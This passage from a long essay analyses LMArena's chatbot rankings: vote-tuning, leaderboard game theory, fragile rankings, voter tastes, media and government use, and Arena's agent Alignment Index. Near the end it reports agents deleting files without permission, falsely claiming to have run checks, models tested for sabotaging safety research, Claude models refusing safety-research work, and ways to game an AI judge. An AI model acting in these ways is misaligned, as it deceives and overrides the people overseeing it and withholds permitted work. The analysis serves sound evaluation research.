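| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

With 70% Arena data, the win rate more than doubled, which the paper reports as a 112% gain. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because the model only drew level with another small model. Still, the change equals about 200 points under the rating formula, and the researchers did not try to find the best recipe.

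LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result is not evidence of gains on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But this correlation comes from models in general and could be much weaker for a model trained on Arena's prompts, which might learn to score well with GPT-4o without improving as much with human voters. Some of the improvement could also come from imitating stronger models' answers, if the training data included them. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps with Arena-like prompts, but the 200 points should not be used to predict an Arena score.

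The MMLU results are weaker evidence that the gains are narrow. Scores fell slightly, but the copy with the most Arena data lost less than the one with 30%. MMLU mainly tests knowledge that a model acquires before this stage of training, so scores might not have risen even if the answers had become more useful. Ordinary requests from outside Arena would have been a better test.

The training was cheap. Each copy was trained on about 166,000 examples, in 1,300 steps of 128. If an example has 1,000 tokens and a high-end processor costs $3 an hour, training one copy takes about five hours and costs around $15. A model a hundred times larger would cost about $1,500 to train, excluding staff and testing.

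Smaller providers can get some of the data for free. In July 2025, Arena published 140,000 recent conversations, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. This is more than the 116,000 or so Arena examples the 70% copy was trained on. So the large providers' advantage probably comes more from getting data earlier than from having more of it.

### When tuning is gaming

LMArena thinks providers should learn from its users. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, it wrote that any non-trivial boost in score "has to come from substantial model improvements", and that early feedback benefits both providers and the public. It also calls understanding human preference critical to evaluating systems designed for people to use.

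There are good reasons to build a model that pleases voters. If voters dislike an assistant that refuses harmless requests or answers a Korean question in English, a provider that fixes the problem has made a better product, and it isn't dishonest to give voters what they like in this way.

But, as with private testing, a real gain in score means only that voters prefer the answers. Arena itself doesn't treat every such gain as an improvement, and uses style control to separate an answer's appearance from its substance. A visitor may vote for a friendly, confident answer and later find that its code doesn't run.

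A practical test for gaming is whether the provider gives its customers the version that wins the votes. The experimental Maverick looks like gaming by this test, because Meta sent one version to the voters and a plainer one to developers. If Meta's reason was that developers want a plain model they can customise, it should have entered that model in the ranking. Other signs of gaming are a gain that disappears under style control and worse performance on other tasks.

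Having to release the tuned model makes tuning more expensive. In the earlier example, a better rank increased a company's sales by 0.1% for three months. If the chattier answers reduced sales by 0.1% over the same period, the company would gain nothing. A provider that sells mostly to consumers risks losing fewer sales than one that sells to programmers, because its customers may have similar tastes to Arena's voters.

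### Why providers would keep tuning

A provider might prefer not to tune for votes but worry that its rivals will. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, study this problem with game theory. Each provider in their model has a true quality, which rivals know but the benchmark's operator doesn't, and chooses how much effort to spend on training that only helps on the benchmark. It then earns

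payoff = reward for its rank − cost of its effort

They assume that a better model scores higher for the same effort, and that each additional unit of effort raises the score by less than the last and costs at least as much. They also assume that the extra effort a weaker model needs to reach the same score as a stronger one doesn't shrink as that score rises.

Under these assumptions, the only possible Nash equilibrium is that nobody tunes and the ranking follows true quality. In a Nash equilibrium, no provider would gain by changing only its own choice. So there is no equilibrium if some provider can pass the model above it by spending less than the higher rank is worth.

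Suppose A's model is slightly better than B's, first place is worth $250,000 more than second, and B can overtake A with $40,000 of tuning. If neither tunes, B gains by starting. A then tunes too and retakes first place, which costs it less because its model is better. B is now spending $40,000 and is still second, so it would rather stop. Once B stops, A has no reason to keep tuning, and once A stops, B gains by tuning again.

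The result depends on large differences in reward between neighbouring ranks. The theorem therefore contradicts the paper's remark that flat rewards cause the race. A prize for first place alone creates a strong reason to overtake the leader, while rewards that fall gradually may not justify the expense of moving up a rank.

Chen and colleagues also leave out outcomes in which providers choose at random. Such outcomes can be stable even when no fixed choice is, as in rock-paper-scissors. Under different assumptions, Qiu, Yu and Xu prove in *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests* that a contest can have a stable outcome without random choices. Their model divides effort into work that improves a model and work that only fits it to the contest. So we can't conclude that leaderboards in general never reach a stable outcome.

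### Giving every model the same preparation

Chen and colleagues examine a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the operator gives every model the same extra training for the benchmark before scoring it. A provider that has already tuned its model then has little left to gain, because the extra training gives every model the easy improvements.

The researchers tested this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. They used a model's size as a stand-in for its quality and fitted curves to its scores as training continued. With no shared training, 18 extra steps were enough for one model to overtake another. After 3,000 shared steps, it would have taken at least 384,668. Each step used eight examples, so the number needed to overtake rose from 144 to at least about 3.1 million.

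The second figure is extrapolated from the curves, and nobody trained a model for that long. The models also differed clearly in size, whereas the best models on Arena are nearly tied and would need less effort to pass each other. The direction of the result is still convincing for a test like Winogrande, where accuracy can't go above 100% and the curves flatten out.

This approach would be much harder to use on a human-vote site. Arena can't retrain closed models without their providers' help, and a provider that did the training itself could do more than the agreed amount. Even if every provider cooperated, visitors would vote on specially trained versions that nobody could buy, which is what people objected to in the Maverick case.

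Training a model for Winogrande, which has correct answers, at least teaches it to do the task, whereas training every model on Arena's votes would teach them all to be long-winded and agreeable, if those traits win votes. Arena's scores are also relative, so they have no maximum, like 100% accuracy, at which the gains must stop.

Weaker measures might work. Arena could give every model the same system prompt, with instructions about length, formatting and tone, so that no provider gained from writing a better one. It could also publish more of its data sooner, so that every provider could tune equally well. Both measures would reduce the advantage of the provider that tries hardest to exploit voters' tastes, although those tastes would still affect the scores.

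### Competition on Arena since 2024

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, ask whether competition makes providers' models more alike. They assume that each provider divides its investment among abilities such as coding and creative writing to maximise its average win rate minus costs. Because win rates change gradually, without the sudden jump in reward that comes with passing a rival, a stable outcome exists if returns on investment diminish quickly enough.

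Providers that are good at turning investment into the same abilities build similar models, while those with different strengths can specialise. If providers keep improving fastest where they are furthest behind, the gaps between them eventually close.

Raman and colleagues compared this with Arena's scores for 422 models between March 2024 and September 2026, in eight categories that were available throughout. Providers did tend to catch up where they were weak. For every additional 10 points a provider trailed the leader in a category, its next model gained about 4.8 points more there. Some of this could be luck, because a model with an unluckily low score is likely to be followed by one with a higher score. The researchers checked and concluded that luck alone did not explain the pattern.

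The gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model also shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth shrank by 66%. Providers' models still differed in their strengths. Google's and Meta's were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak in coding and maths, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's had a different pattern.

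None of this shows how much of the catching up was real improvement. A provider could close a gap in creative writing by producing better stories or by learning which stories Arena's visitors vote for, and the score would look the same. Raman and colleagues also found that models within 150 points of Arena's leader received 70% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which developers use many companies' models. But 150 points is nearly three times the gap between first and fiftieth place in the autumn 2026 table, so developers could have disagreed with Arena about the order of all fifty and still produced the same result.

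The crowding makes the race that Chen and colleagues describe more likely. When models' scores are closer together, a provider needs less tuning to pass the next model, but first place is still worth as much in an advertisement.

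## What the rankings measure when votes are honest

Even when every vote is honest and no provider tries to game the site, a model's rank depends on which votes come in, who casts them and what those voters ask. A few votes can decide the order of two close models. A large, stable lead is more informative, but it still reflects the tastes of the people who use the site.

### How few votes a top place can depend on

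*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* describes a way to find the votes that keep one model ranked above another. The method fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, then estimates how much removing each vote would change the gap between two chosen models. It removes the votes that most support the higher-ranked model, recalculates the scores and checks whether the order has changed. Because the scores are recalculated, every reversal the method reports is real, but it can miss reversals that depend on several votes together.

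The table shows how many votes or games the researchers had to remove to change first place.

| Data | Total | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena text, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Arena text, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Arena vision | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| Arena web development | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Arena search | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
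| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| Men's professional tennis matches | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, expert votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In both of the decisive Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to a much weaker model. One visitor had asked how to make an installable Python package, and the other had asked for C++ project ideas for a student's CV. The researchers used GPT-5.1 as a judge, and it rated GPT-4's answer clearly better both times. Without those two votes, this version of GPT-4 swaps places in the ranking with another version.

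The sample is old and covers 64 models, with an average of about 1,800 votes each. Two upsets like these move a typical model's score by about a point, while its margin of error is about 16 points. The votes therefore had not established which version was better.

MT-bench is a set of 80 fixed questions, and the researchers suggest that its ranking is more robust because it uses carefully designed questions and expert voters. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also compares only six models, and its top two must have been tens of points apart for the order to survive so many removals. The gap between models' scores clearly matters. When the researchers took the second-placed model out of the Arena data, they had to remove 38 votes instead of 2 to change the leader.

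Oyarhoseini and colleagues compared removing votes with reversing them and adding new ones.

| Data | Votes removed | Votes reversed | Votes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena text, human votes | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Arena vision | 50 | 25 | no change found |
| Arena web development | 179 | 12 | no change found |
| MT-bench, expert votes | 92 | 46 | no change found |

Reversing a vote removes it and adds the opposite one, so it should have about twice the effect of either change alone. The 12 reversals on the web development data should therefore match about 24 removals, which is much closer to the 18 in the earlier study than to the 179 here. About 24 well-chosen additions should also have been enough, far below the study's limit of 5% of the data, so the search probably missed them. A low count proves that a ranking is fragile, but a high count may only mean that the search missed a smaller set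 of changes.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to finish far enough ahead that the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average, but only 19 removals at one boundary in the middle of the Arena table. That seems too few, because removing 19 votes should move a typical model there by less than 10 points. The intervals in this test may have been too narrow.

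Removing a whole model had broader effects. Dropping the most influential one from the Arena sample, along with its 6% of the votes, changed the ranks of 28 others, one of them by ten places.

### Why fragility is not evidence of fraud

Both methods identify the votes that most affect a ranking in data already collected, whether or not those votes were honest. If two votes decide an election, two voters could have changed the result, but that is no reason to suspect them of cheating. The NBA ranking is nearly as fragile as Arena's, even though it is based on game results rather than votes.

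Removing votes at random affects the rankings much less. In the first study, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials that each deleted a random 1% of the Arena sample, or about 575 votes. In every other dataset, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials.

An influential vote may come from a careless visitor or from someone with unusual tastes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues recommend responding to fragile rankings with cautious reporting, more data or a delayed update, and they advise against treating fragility as evidence that the data are invalid. Replacing people with an AI judge wouldn't necessarily make the rankings less fragile, since removing just 9 of the AI judge's votes changed the leader in the Arena data.

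### Who votes and what they ask

Outsiders know little about Arena's voters. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) notes that a large 2025 release of votes has no demographic details, so the language of the prompt is the only way to group voters. The most common languages were English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. Chen and colleagues analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 for *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. About 57% of the votes were on English prompts, and the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of all votes.

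Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted the prompts behind 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 by topic. About 30% were about programming and AI, which suggests that developers are overrepresented. More than 1,000 were simple greetings, and voters still picked a winner for 79% of them. Another 205 asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". These greetings and letter-counting questions reveal little about a model, but they make up only about 1% of the total, so they probably have little effect on the rankings.

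The effect of voters' backgrounds is less clear. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow had 23,404 people from 22 demographic groups in the US and UK talk to 28 models. Preferences differed most by age, and a model's rank could change substantially between age groups. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruits people for studies and so benefits if representative samples matter. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) reports nearly the same ranking in every political, age and gender group when people judged how persuasive models were. People of different ages may want different things from a chatbot but find similar arguments convincing.

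### How well votes track accuracy

Voters reward accurate answers. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, studied 128,317 English-language battles from 2024 and 2025. An AI judge scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. The researchers then estimated how accuracy, length, formatting and other features affected votes, and found that accuracy had the largest effect.

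| Difference between two otherwise similar answers | How often an average voter prefers the first |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 against 3 | 73% |
| Accuracy of 10 against 7 | 57% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |

Voters therefore punish bad answers much more reliably than they distinguish good ones from excellent ones. About 16% of voters seemed to give accuracy no weight, though the AI judge's mistakes could explain some of this. A second AI judge agreed with the first about 81% of the time on whether an answer's accuracy was low, medium or high.

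Votes are easier to check on mathematics questions because many have a definite answer. Jung and colleagues found 2,143 battles on such questions in which two AI models grading the answers agreed about whether each was correct. Exactly one answer was correct in 23% of these battles, and voters chose it 74% of the time. The problems on which voters made mistakes included complex formulas and calculations of discounts or taxes. Both answers were correct in 67% of the battles, and voters still picked a winner in more than half of those.

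This limits how much accuracy can affect a score. Suppose model A answers 90% of maths questions correctly and model B answers 80%, with independent errors. A alone is right in 18% of battles, and B alone in 8%. If voters choose the correct answer 74% of the time in those battles and split evenly in the rest, A wins about 52% of all battles. B makes twice as many mistakes but scores only about 17 points lower. The 60% win rate for a longer answer is worth about 70 points before style control.

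There is less evidence on whether voters agree with experts. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) notes that Arena's original 2024 paper found that they did. But the leading models have since moved much closer together, which makes choosing between them harder.

A more recent comparison is less encouraging, though it did not involve Arena's visitors. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares crowd workers' ratings of summaries with experts' ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.02 for coherence, 0.06 for relevance and below zero for consistency and fluency. Two AI judges agreed with the experts better than the crowd did on three of the four criteria. Arena's visitors have an easier task, because they compare two answers to their own question, and they have more reason to read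 carefully.

### How rankings change by language, task and person

A model can rank well overall but poorly for a particular group of users. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate rankings to Arena votes in different languages, using data on 52 models and 116 languages. The overall top five models differed from their overall ranks by 5 to 14 places on average across language families. Grok 4, one of the five, ranked last in the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

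Some of these differences must be due to chance. The researchers fitted a ranking to any group with at least 50 votes, which can mean about two votes per model. They also tested each group's ranking on the votes they had used to fit it, so it was bound to look more accurate than the overall ranking.

Moondra and colleagues also report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that an opposite vote on the same two models offsets them. This happens when one model in each pair wins 64% of the time, and it doesn't require groups of voters with conflicting tastes.

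A few of the differences between tasks are more convincing. Jung and colleagues calculated the correlation between each topic's ranking and the overall one. It was above 0.93 for home maintenance and server administration, but 0.70 for web page development and 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall but first in maths, where it won 138 battles and lost 30, a margin far too large to be luck.

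Jung and colleagues built an interface that ranks models on topics the user selects and weights. Users can read example prompts before deciding whether a topic fits their needs. A company making a tutoring app could leave out software development and give more weight to explanations for teenagers. Ten people with experience of developing or evaluating AI tried the interface in 45-minute sessions, which could show how they would use it but not whether they would choose better models.

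These custom rankings have much wider margins of error. If the dataset's 53 mid-level topics were equally large, each would have about 2,600 votes, or roughly 100 per model. The 95% margin would be almost 70 points, wider than the gap between first and fiftieth place on Arena's main table in autumn 2026. A user who tries enough combinations could also find one that happens to put a favourite model first. The interface should work best for shortlisting models based on a few large, relevant topics.

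Rankings for individual people are noisier still. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) compares the rankings of 115 active Arena users with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.04 when users' rankings were calculated with the Bradley–Terry model and 0.43 when they were calculated with Elo from the same votes. For 57% of users, the order of models was indistinguishable from random, so much of the apparent disagreement could come from having too few votes per person.

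Fradkin and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating how tastes vary across the whole group. The average voter slightly prefers an answer with a table, for example, but about 42% of voters prefer one without. When they simulated users choosing one of ten models for all their prompts, 53% were better off with a model other than the one that best suited the average user. So even if a leaderboard measured average preference perfectly, its top model would be the wrong choice for many people.

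Some questions have no answer that all voters could agree on. Jung and colleagues found 1,158 prompts about political or historical disputes. In 81 battles where voters picked a winner and at least one answer took a side, answers that took a side won 54% of the time, which is too close to half to show a preference. On such questions, a different group of voters could produce a different ranking without either group being wrong.

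### Rising standards

Voters' expectations also change as AI improves. To measure this, Chen and colleagues compared votes on the same pairs of models over time. They used only models with fixed open weights and dated versions that providers describe as fixed. Because the names were hidden, voters couldn't mark a model down for being old.

The share of votes for "both answers were bad" averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

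Several other explanations seem unlikely. The monthly rise was still 1.63 points after the researchers adjusted for the prompts' language, content and difficulty, and changes to the website didn't explain it either. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. However, the study identified voters by network address, which several people can share. The data also contained no prompt text, so the adjustments may have missed a shift toward harder questions. The votes end in August 2024, and standards may have changed at a different pace since then.

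Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. When they picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend over the year. Rising standards therefore have little effect on the order of models at any one time.

The average rating of the models in battles rose by 245 points between May 2023 and August 2024, but the share of "both are bad" votes across the site was about the same at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%). The higher ratings showed that visitors preferred the new models to the old ones, but not that visitors were more satisfied. A provider that saw an unchanged model rejected more often could also wrongly conclude that the model had got worse.

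Rising standards among voters could also shrink the gaps between scores slightly. Suppose 19% of votes are ordinary ties and the stronger model wins two-thirds of the decisive votes. Chen and colleagues count "both are bad" votes as ties in their ratings. With that method, an increase in "both are bad" votes from 15.5% to 23.3% of the total reduces the gap from about 77 points to 68, although neither model has changed.

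Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models in the battles as a reference, so that a site could report both how well a model meets a fixed standard and how satisfied people are with it now. For each of 18 models, they estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from other pairs and subtracted it from the model's results. This reduced the average rise in those votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

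### The case for human votes

The best argument for human votes is that visitors keep asking new questions, so training on old ones helps less than it would with a fixed exam. Some questions recur, and about 9% of the votes in Chen and colleagues' data were on prompts Arena had flagged as very common. But memorising the answer to the strawberry question would have helped in only about 0.15% of the 2025 battles Jung and colleagues studied.

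The questions also come from people who want an answer, in many languages and on subjects that test designers might not think of. An exam gives two correct answers the same mark, but one may be much easier to follow, so voters who prefer one of two correct maths solutions aren't necessarily being careless. Jung and colleagues most often found a direct answer or helpful extra context in the solutions that won those battles.

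Individual votes are noisy, but combining many of them can still produce a stable ranking. In the persuasion study, people often disagreed about individual conversations, yet different groups ranked the models almost identically. That agreement doesn't guarantee that they ranked the models on the right quality. Their ranking agreed only moderately with one based on a formal measure of argument quality.

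Arena's votes also broadly agree with conventional benchmarks. Fradkin and colleagues compared them with an index of seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. Voters preferred models with higher index scores, even after the researchers accounted for the accuracy and style of each answer. Benchmarks and votes have different weaknesses, so a model that does well on both is more likely to be good than a model that does well on just one. But the 105 models varied widely in ability, so this agreement is better evidence that votes separate strong models from weak ones than that they rank the top ten correctly.

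## How labs, journalists and governments use the rankings

The harm a wrong rank does depends on how people use it. A person who picks a slightly worse chatbot from the top of Arena's table loses almost nothing. A newspaper that announces a new leader based on a gap of a few points misinforms many readers, and a government that mistook popularity for safety could approve a dangerous product.

### Labs

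AI companies quote Arena most visibly when they launch a model. On 17 November 2025, xAI introduced Grok 4.1 as the leader of Arena's text leaderboard, with 1483 points. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro the next day and announced that it was in first place with 1501. Few customers would notice the difference, since under the rating formula an 18-point lead means winning about 53% of battles between the two models.

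Arena itself sometimes highlights a model's first place in a narrower category. In a June 2026 post collected on Backlist's *@arena* page, it ranked GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, tenth on its new leaderboard for agents and called it "the #1 open model by a wide margin".

If an announcement misleads a customer, they pay for a model that suits them less well, and the provider keeps the sale. But a high rank is still a good enough reason to shortlist a model for an ordinary chat product, because the customer can easily test a few models on a day of real work.

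Labs can also use Arena to choose between versions before launch, as Meta may have done with up to 27 of them ahead of Llama 4. Luck is a smaller problem here than it is for readers of the public table. If one of two versions is truly 10 points better, it scores higher about 76% of the time with 1,200 votes each, and about 87% of the time with 3,000 votes each. A lab that picks the wrong one gives up only 10 points. It could lose much more if voters prefer a version for its bad qualities, as the flattering GPT-4o update showed. So votes seem a reasonable way to choose between versions that have already done equally well on the lab's own tests of accuracy and safety.

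Some developers go further and train on the votes. In October 2026, Arena described training image generators on 5 million of its own votes, together with written scoring criteria. The training lifted one of them, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard. The written criteria may explain part of the gain, but the result is still awkward for a company that wants people to trust its ranking, because it shows how far a model can climb when its developer has enough votes to train on.

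Labs rely on evidence other than user rankings to assess safety. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three kinds: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

### Journalists

The press has for years reported it as news when a model takes first place, sometimes carefully. When an experimental Gemini model passed OpenAI's best in November 2024, the technology site VentureBeat also reported that the model fell to fourth once Arena adjusted for style. Other coverage is less careful, such as a June 2026 headline in which Constantin called Arena the leaderboard that "everyone uses". Arena encourages this by titling its website "The Official AI Ranking", although no government or standards body has given it that status.

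Comparisons between countries are more error-prone. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report that journalists often quote, used Arena scores in 2025 to measure the gap between the best American and Chinese models. It reported that the American lead had shrunk from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025.

A percentage of an Arena score has no real meaning, because the scale has no natural zero. If the Chinese model scored about 1,360, a gap of 1.70% is 23 points. If Arena had added 1,000 points to every score, the same gap would be 1.0%, with no change in the models or the votes. A clearer description of the gap is that voters would have preferred the American model in about 53% of battles. The lead did shrink a great deal, from roughly 100 points, but the scores measure how much people liked the answers, so they are weak evidence about which country is ahead in research or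 in military uses of AI.

Journalists who report a launch-day score as the public's verdict may now be reporting a prediction that includes no human votes. Since July 2026, Arena has published AutoEval scores for models that are still waiting for enough votes. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, these scores come from reward models, which are AI models trained to predict which answer people will prefer.

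Journalists who report a false or lucky rank risk little more than a correction, but their readers include investors and customers who won't check it. The provider profits from the coverage, and so might a trader who has bet on the result. Journalists can check a rank in a few minutes, because the rank spread is on the same page. They can usually conclude from a first place that Arena's visitors liked the model's answers about as much as those of its closest rivals, or slightly more, which isn't enough to call it "the world's best AI".

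### Governments

Governments show little sign of relying on human-vote rankings. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also consider other evidence, including benchmarks and the number of users. An Arena score could in theory count as a benchmark, but the Act doesn't impose any duties based on a model's rank.

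In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the American standards agency NIST, ran its own tests to compare Chinese and American models. It put models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic through 19 benchmarks. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested whether models working as coding assistants inside an AI lab would sabotage safety research, a risk that visitors to Arena would not see. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues report no confirmed sabotage by the four leading models they tested, though two Claude models often refused to take part in safety research.

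Procurement is harder to observe. An official choosing an office chat assistant may well look at Arena before listing products to consider, and might not record doing so. That seems harmless as long as the office then tries the products on its own documents. Writing a minimum rank into the tender would be a mistake, because a supplier competing for a $10 million contract could afford far more false votes than a trader could, and honest suppliers could not prove what had happened.

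A legal threshold would be worse. A law that placed extra duties on every model scoring 1,500 or more would have covered ten models on Arena's text leaderboard on 22 November 2026 and exempted the eleventh, which scored 1,498. That two-point shortfall is within the usual margin of error, so chance could have decided whether the law covered the model. Providers would also want lower scores instead of higher ones, and could probably get them with a system prompt that asked for curt, unformatted answers. And because the scores are relative, the meaning of 1,500 would change as new models arrived.

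Governments most need to avoid judging a model's safety by its rank. Visitors vote on answers to their own mostly ordinary requests, so the votes give almost no evidence of how a model would respond to someone planning an attack. A model that correctly refuses to help such a person may even lose the vote. At most, the rankings give governments a rough idea of which chat products people like and how close the competition is.

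### What a report of a rank should state

Anyone who quotes a rank could prevent most of these errors by adding the few details listed in the table. Some of the table's examples come from Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), a ranking of agents on coding work based on about a million sessions.

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact version, including its effort setting | On 22 November, Claude Opus 5.5 was second on the Coding Index at its "Max" setting (1,380) and fifth at "High" (1,315) |
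| Score and margin of error | The leader's margin in the autumn text table was 10 points, more than most leads |
| Number of votes, and whether people cast them | A score for a new model may be an AutoEval forecast |
| Category and any style adjustment | Claude Fable 5.2 led the Coding Index by 107 points but was outside the top fifteen on the vote-based software and IT leaderboard |
| Date and method | Arena changes its formulas as well as its data |
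| Whether the provider tested other versions | Picking the best of many adds a false gain |

Cost also belongs in the report if the reader is choosing a product. The median coding task cost $33.11 with Fable 5.2 and $8.60 with Opus 5.5, both at their highest settings. At medium effort, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 1,190 and its median task cost $0.22.

The date of a ranking matters because the scoring scale can change. In August 2026, the agent leaderboard gave results as a percentage improvement, with Claude Opus 5 at +12.19% (Arena, 2026). By November it used an index with scores above 1,000, so scores from the two months can't be compared directly.

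Arena also changed what some of its signals measure. Until 30 September, its steerability score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user complained. A model that fixed eight of its ten mistakes would have scored 80%, while one that made a single mistake and didn't fix it would have scored zero. Arena now judges every turn, so getting things right the first time counts. In October it also changed its signal for errors in command-line work and warned that many models had shifted as a result, though the models themselves were no better or worse.

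A responsible report on an imaginary model could be as short as this: "Model X, at high effort, scored 1526 on Arena's text leaderboard on 1 November, with style control. The margin of error is 10 points, based on 4,273 votes, so the model could rank anywhere from first to third. The company would not say how many other versions it tested." Arena doesn't publish the number of versions tested, so a journalist has to ask the provider, and a refusal to answer is worth reporting.

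### Arena's Alignment Index

Arena has begun to publish rankings that look much more like safety findings. The most prominent is the Alignment Index of 8 October 2026, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions in which people gave work to AI agents. It tracks three kinds of failure:

- unauthorised actions, such as deleting files without permission
- false attribution, which means crediting a statement or fact to the wrong source
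- deceptive completion, such as claiming to have run a check that the agent never ran

None of these is a vote. The index probably shares the published method of Arena's other agent rankings, in which Arena draws the main model for each session at random and records what happens. It then compares the average outcome for each model with the average across all models:

effect of model m = average outcome in sessions with m − average outcome across all models

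Arena assigns models to tasks at random, so a model can't score well merely by attracting easy tasks. It also corrects for drawing some models more often than others, and gives recent sessions more weight.

Users' opinions count in the main agent ranking. People can approve or disapprove of each reply, and Arena also compares the number of messages that praise the agent with the number that complain. Someone who recognised the target model could click "approve" every time, much as in targeted voting. The Alignment Index lists no such signal, so it can't be manipulated this way.

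A cheater could still choose the tasks. If the 90,000 sessions were spread evenly, each model would have about 3,300. Suppose one model fails in 5% of its sessions, or 165. A rival could add 100 sessions with confusing instructions about permissions and, if the model failed in all of them, raise its failure rate to 7.8%. The model's own provider could instead add 1,000 simple, harmless tasks and lower the rate to 3.8%. Either would have to recognise the model early in each session and abandon sessions with other models. Nobody appears to have tested either attack.

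Providers can also train a model to avoid appearing to fail. An agent that writes "this should now work" claims less than one that writes "I tested this", even if neither ran a test. Whether this helps depends on who reads the transcripts. People can't realistically read 90,000 long sessions, so an AI judge presumably reads most of them, as one already does for Arena's command-line signal.

AI judges' mistakes matter most when failures are rare. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports that at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, only 0.6% of the judges' flags were correct at first. The company raised this to 49%, partly by requiring several runs of the judge to agree, and still caught all of the worst failures in its test set. Arena's agents probably fail more often than school software does, so Arena's flags should be more reliable. But suppose a judge catches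 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 3% of good sessions. A model that fails 1% of the time would seem to fail 3.9% of the time, and one that fails 2% of the time would seem to fail 4.7% of the time. The ranking would be right, but the second model would seem to fail only about a fifth more often than the first, when it actually fails twice as often.

The judge's own habits could also affect the order. Arena's researchers found in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people prefer those answers. That finding is about choices between answers, and a judge that looks for specific failures may be less biased. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) report in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that judges also become more lenient when they check a rule as part of a longer list. If Arena added more kinds of failure and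 had one judge check them all at once, every model could seem to improve.

Small differences would mean little even with a perfect judge, because a 5% failure rate measured over 3,300 sessions has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. The order of closely ranked models is therefore as uncertain here as on the text leaderboard. The ranking is also easy to misread. Arena's summary lists GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models, which readers could take to mean the top three, but IT之家 reported that Opus 5.5 was sixth.

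The index has one advantage over conventional safety tests, which is that Arena's sessions come from people with work to do. Sheahan and Carroll point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) that handwritten test prompts can be narrow and that a model may recognise them as tests. But Arena's sessions contain only the situations that ordinary users happen to create. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) is broader, with 904 scenarios and 37 kinds of behaviour, including scheming, but its situations are artificial.

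Arena says alignment is improving with each generation of models. Part of the improvement may come from greater competence, because a model that can run a check is less likely to report falsely that it ran one. A business could reasonably use the index to decide which agents need closer supervision, but the index doesn't show that any of them can safely work on company files unsupervised.

On 3 December, Arena published a second safety ranking that also involves no votes. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026) that Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations. It gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models, in an environment with no internet connection, and other AI models graded the results. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average. Rates ranged from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, a gap too large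 to be due to chance.

The repeated runs are the most useful part. M3.1 Flash complied at least once in five tries with 68.3% of the requests. If every request had the same 44.2% chance of compliance on each try, that figure would be about 95%, so the model must refuse some requests quite consistently and comply with others almost every time. The report also stated that the results were a preview and that they excluded closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, as a careful account of a ranking should. Without those models, the results could not support a headline claiming that open models are less safe than closed ones.

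### Independent test suites

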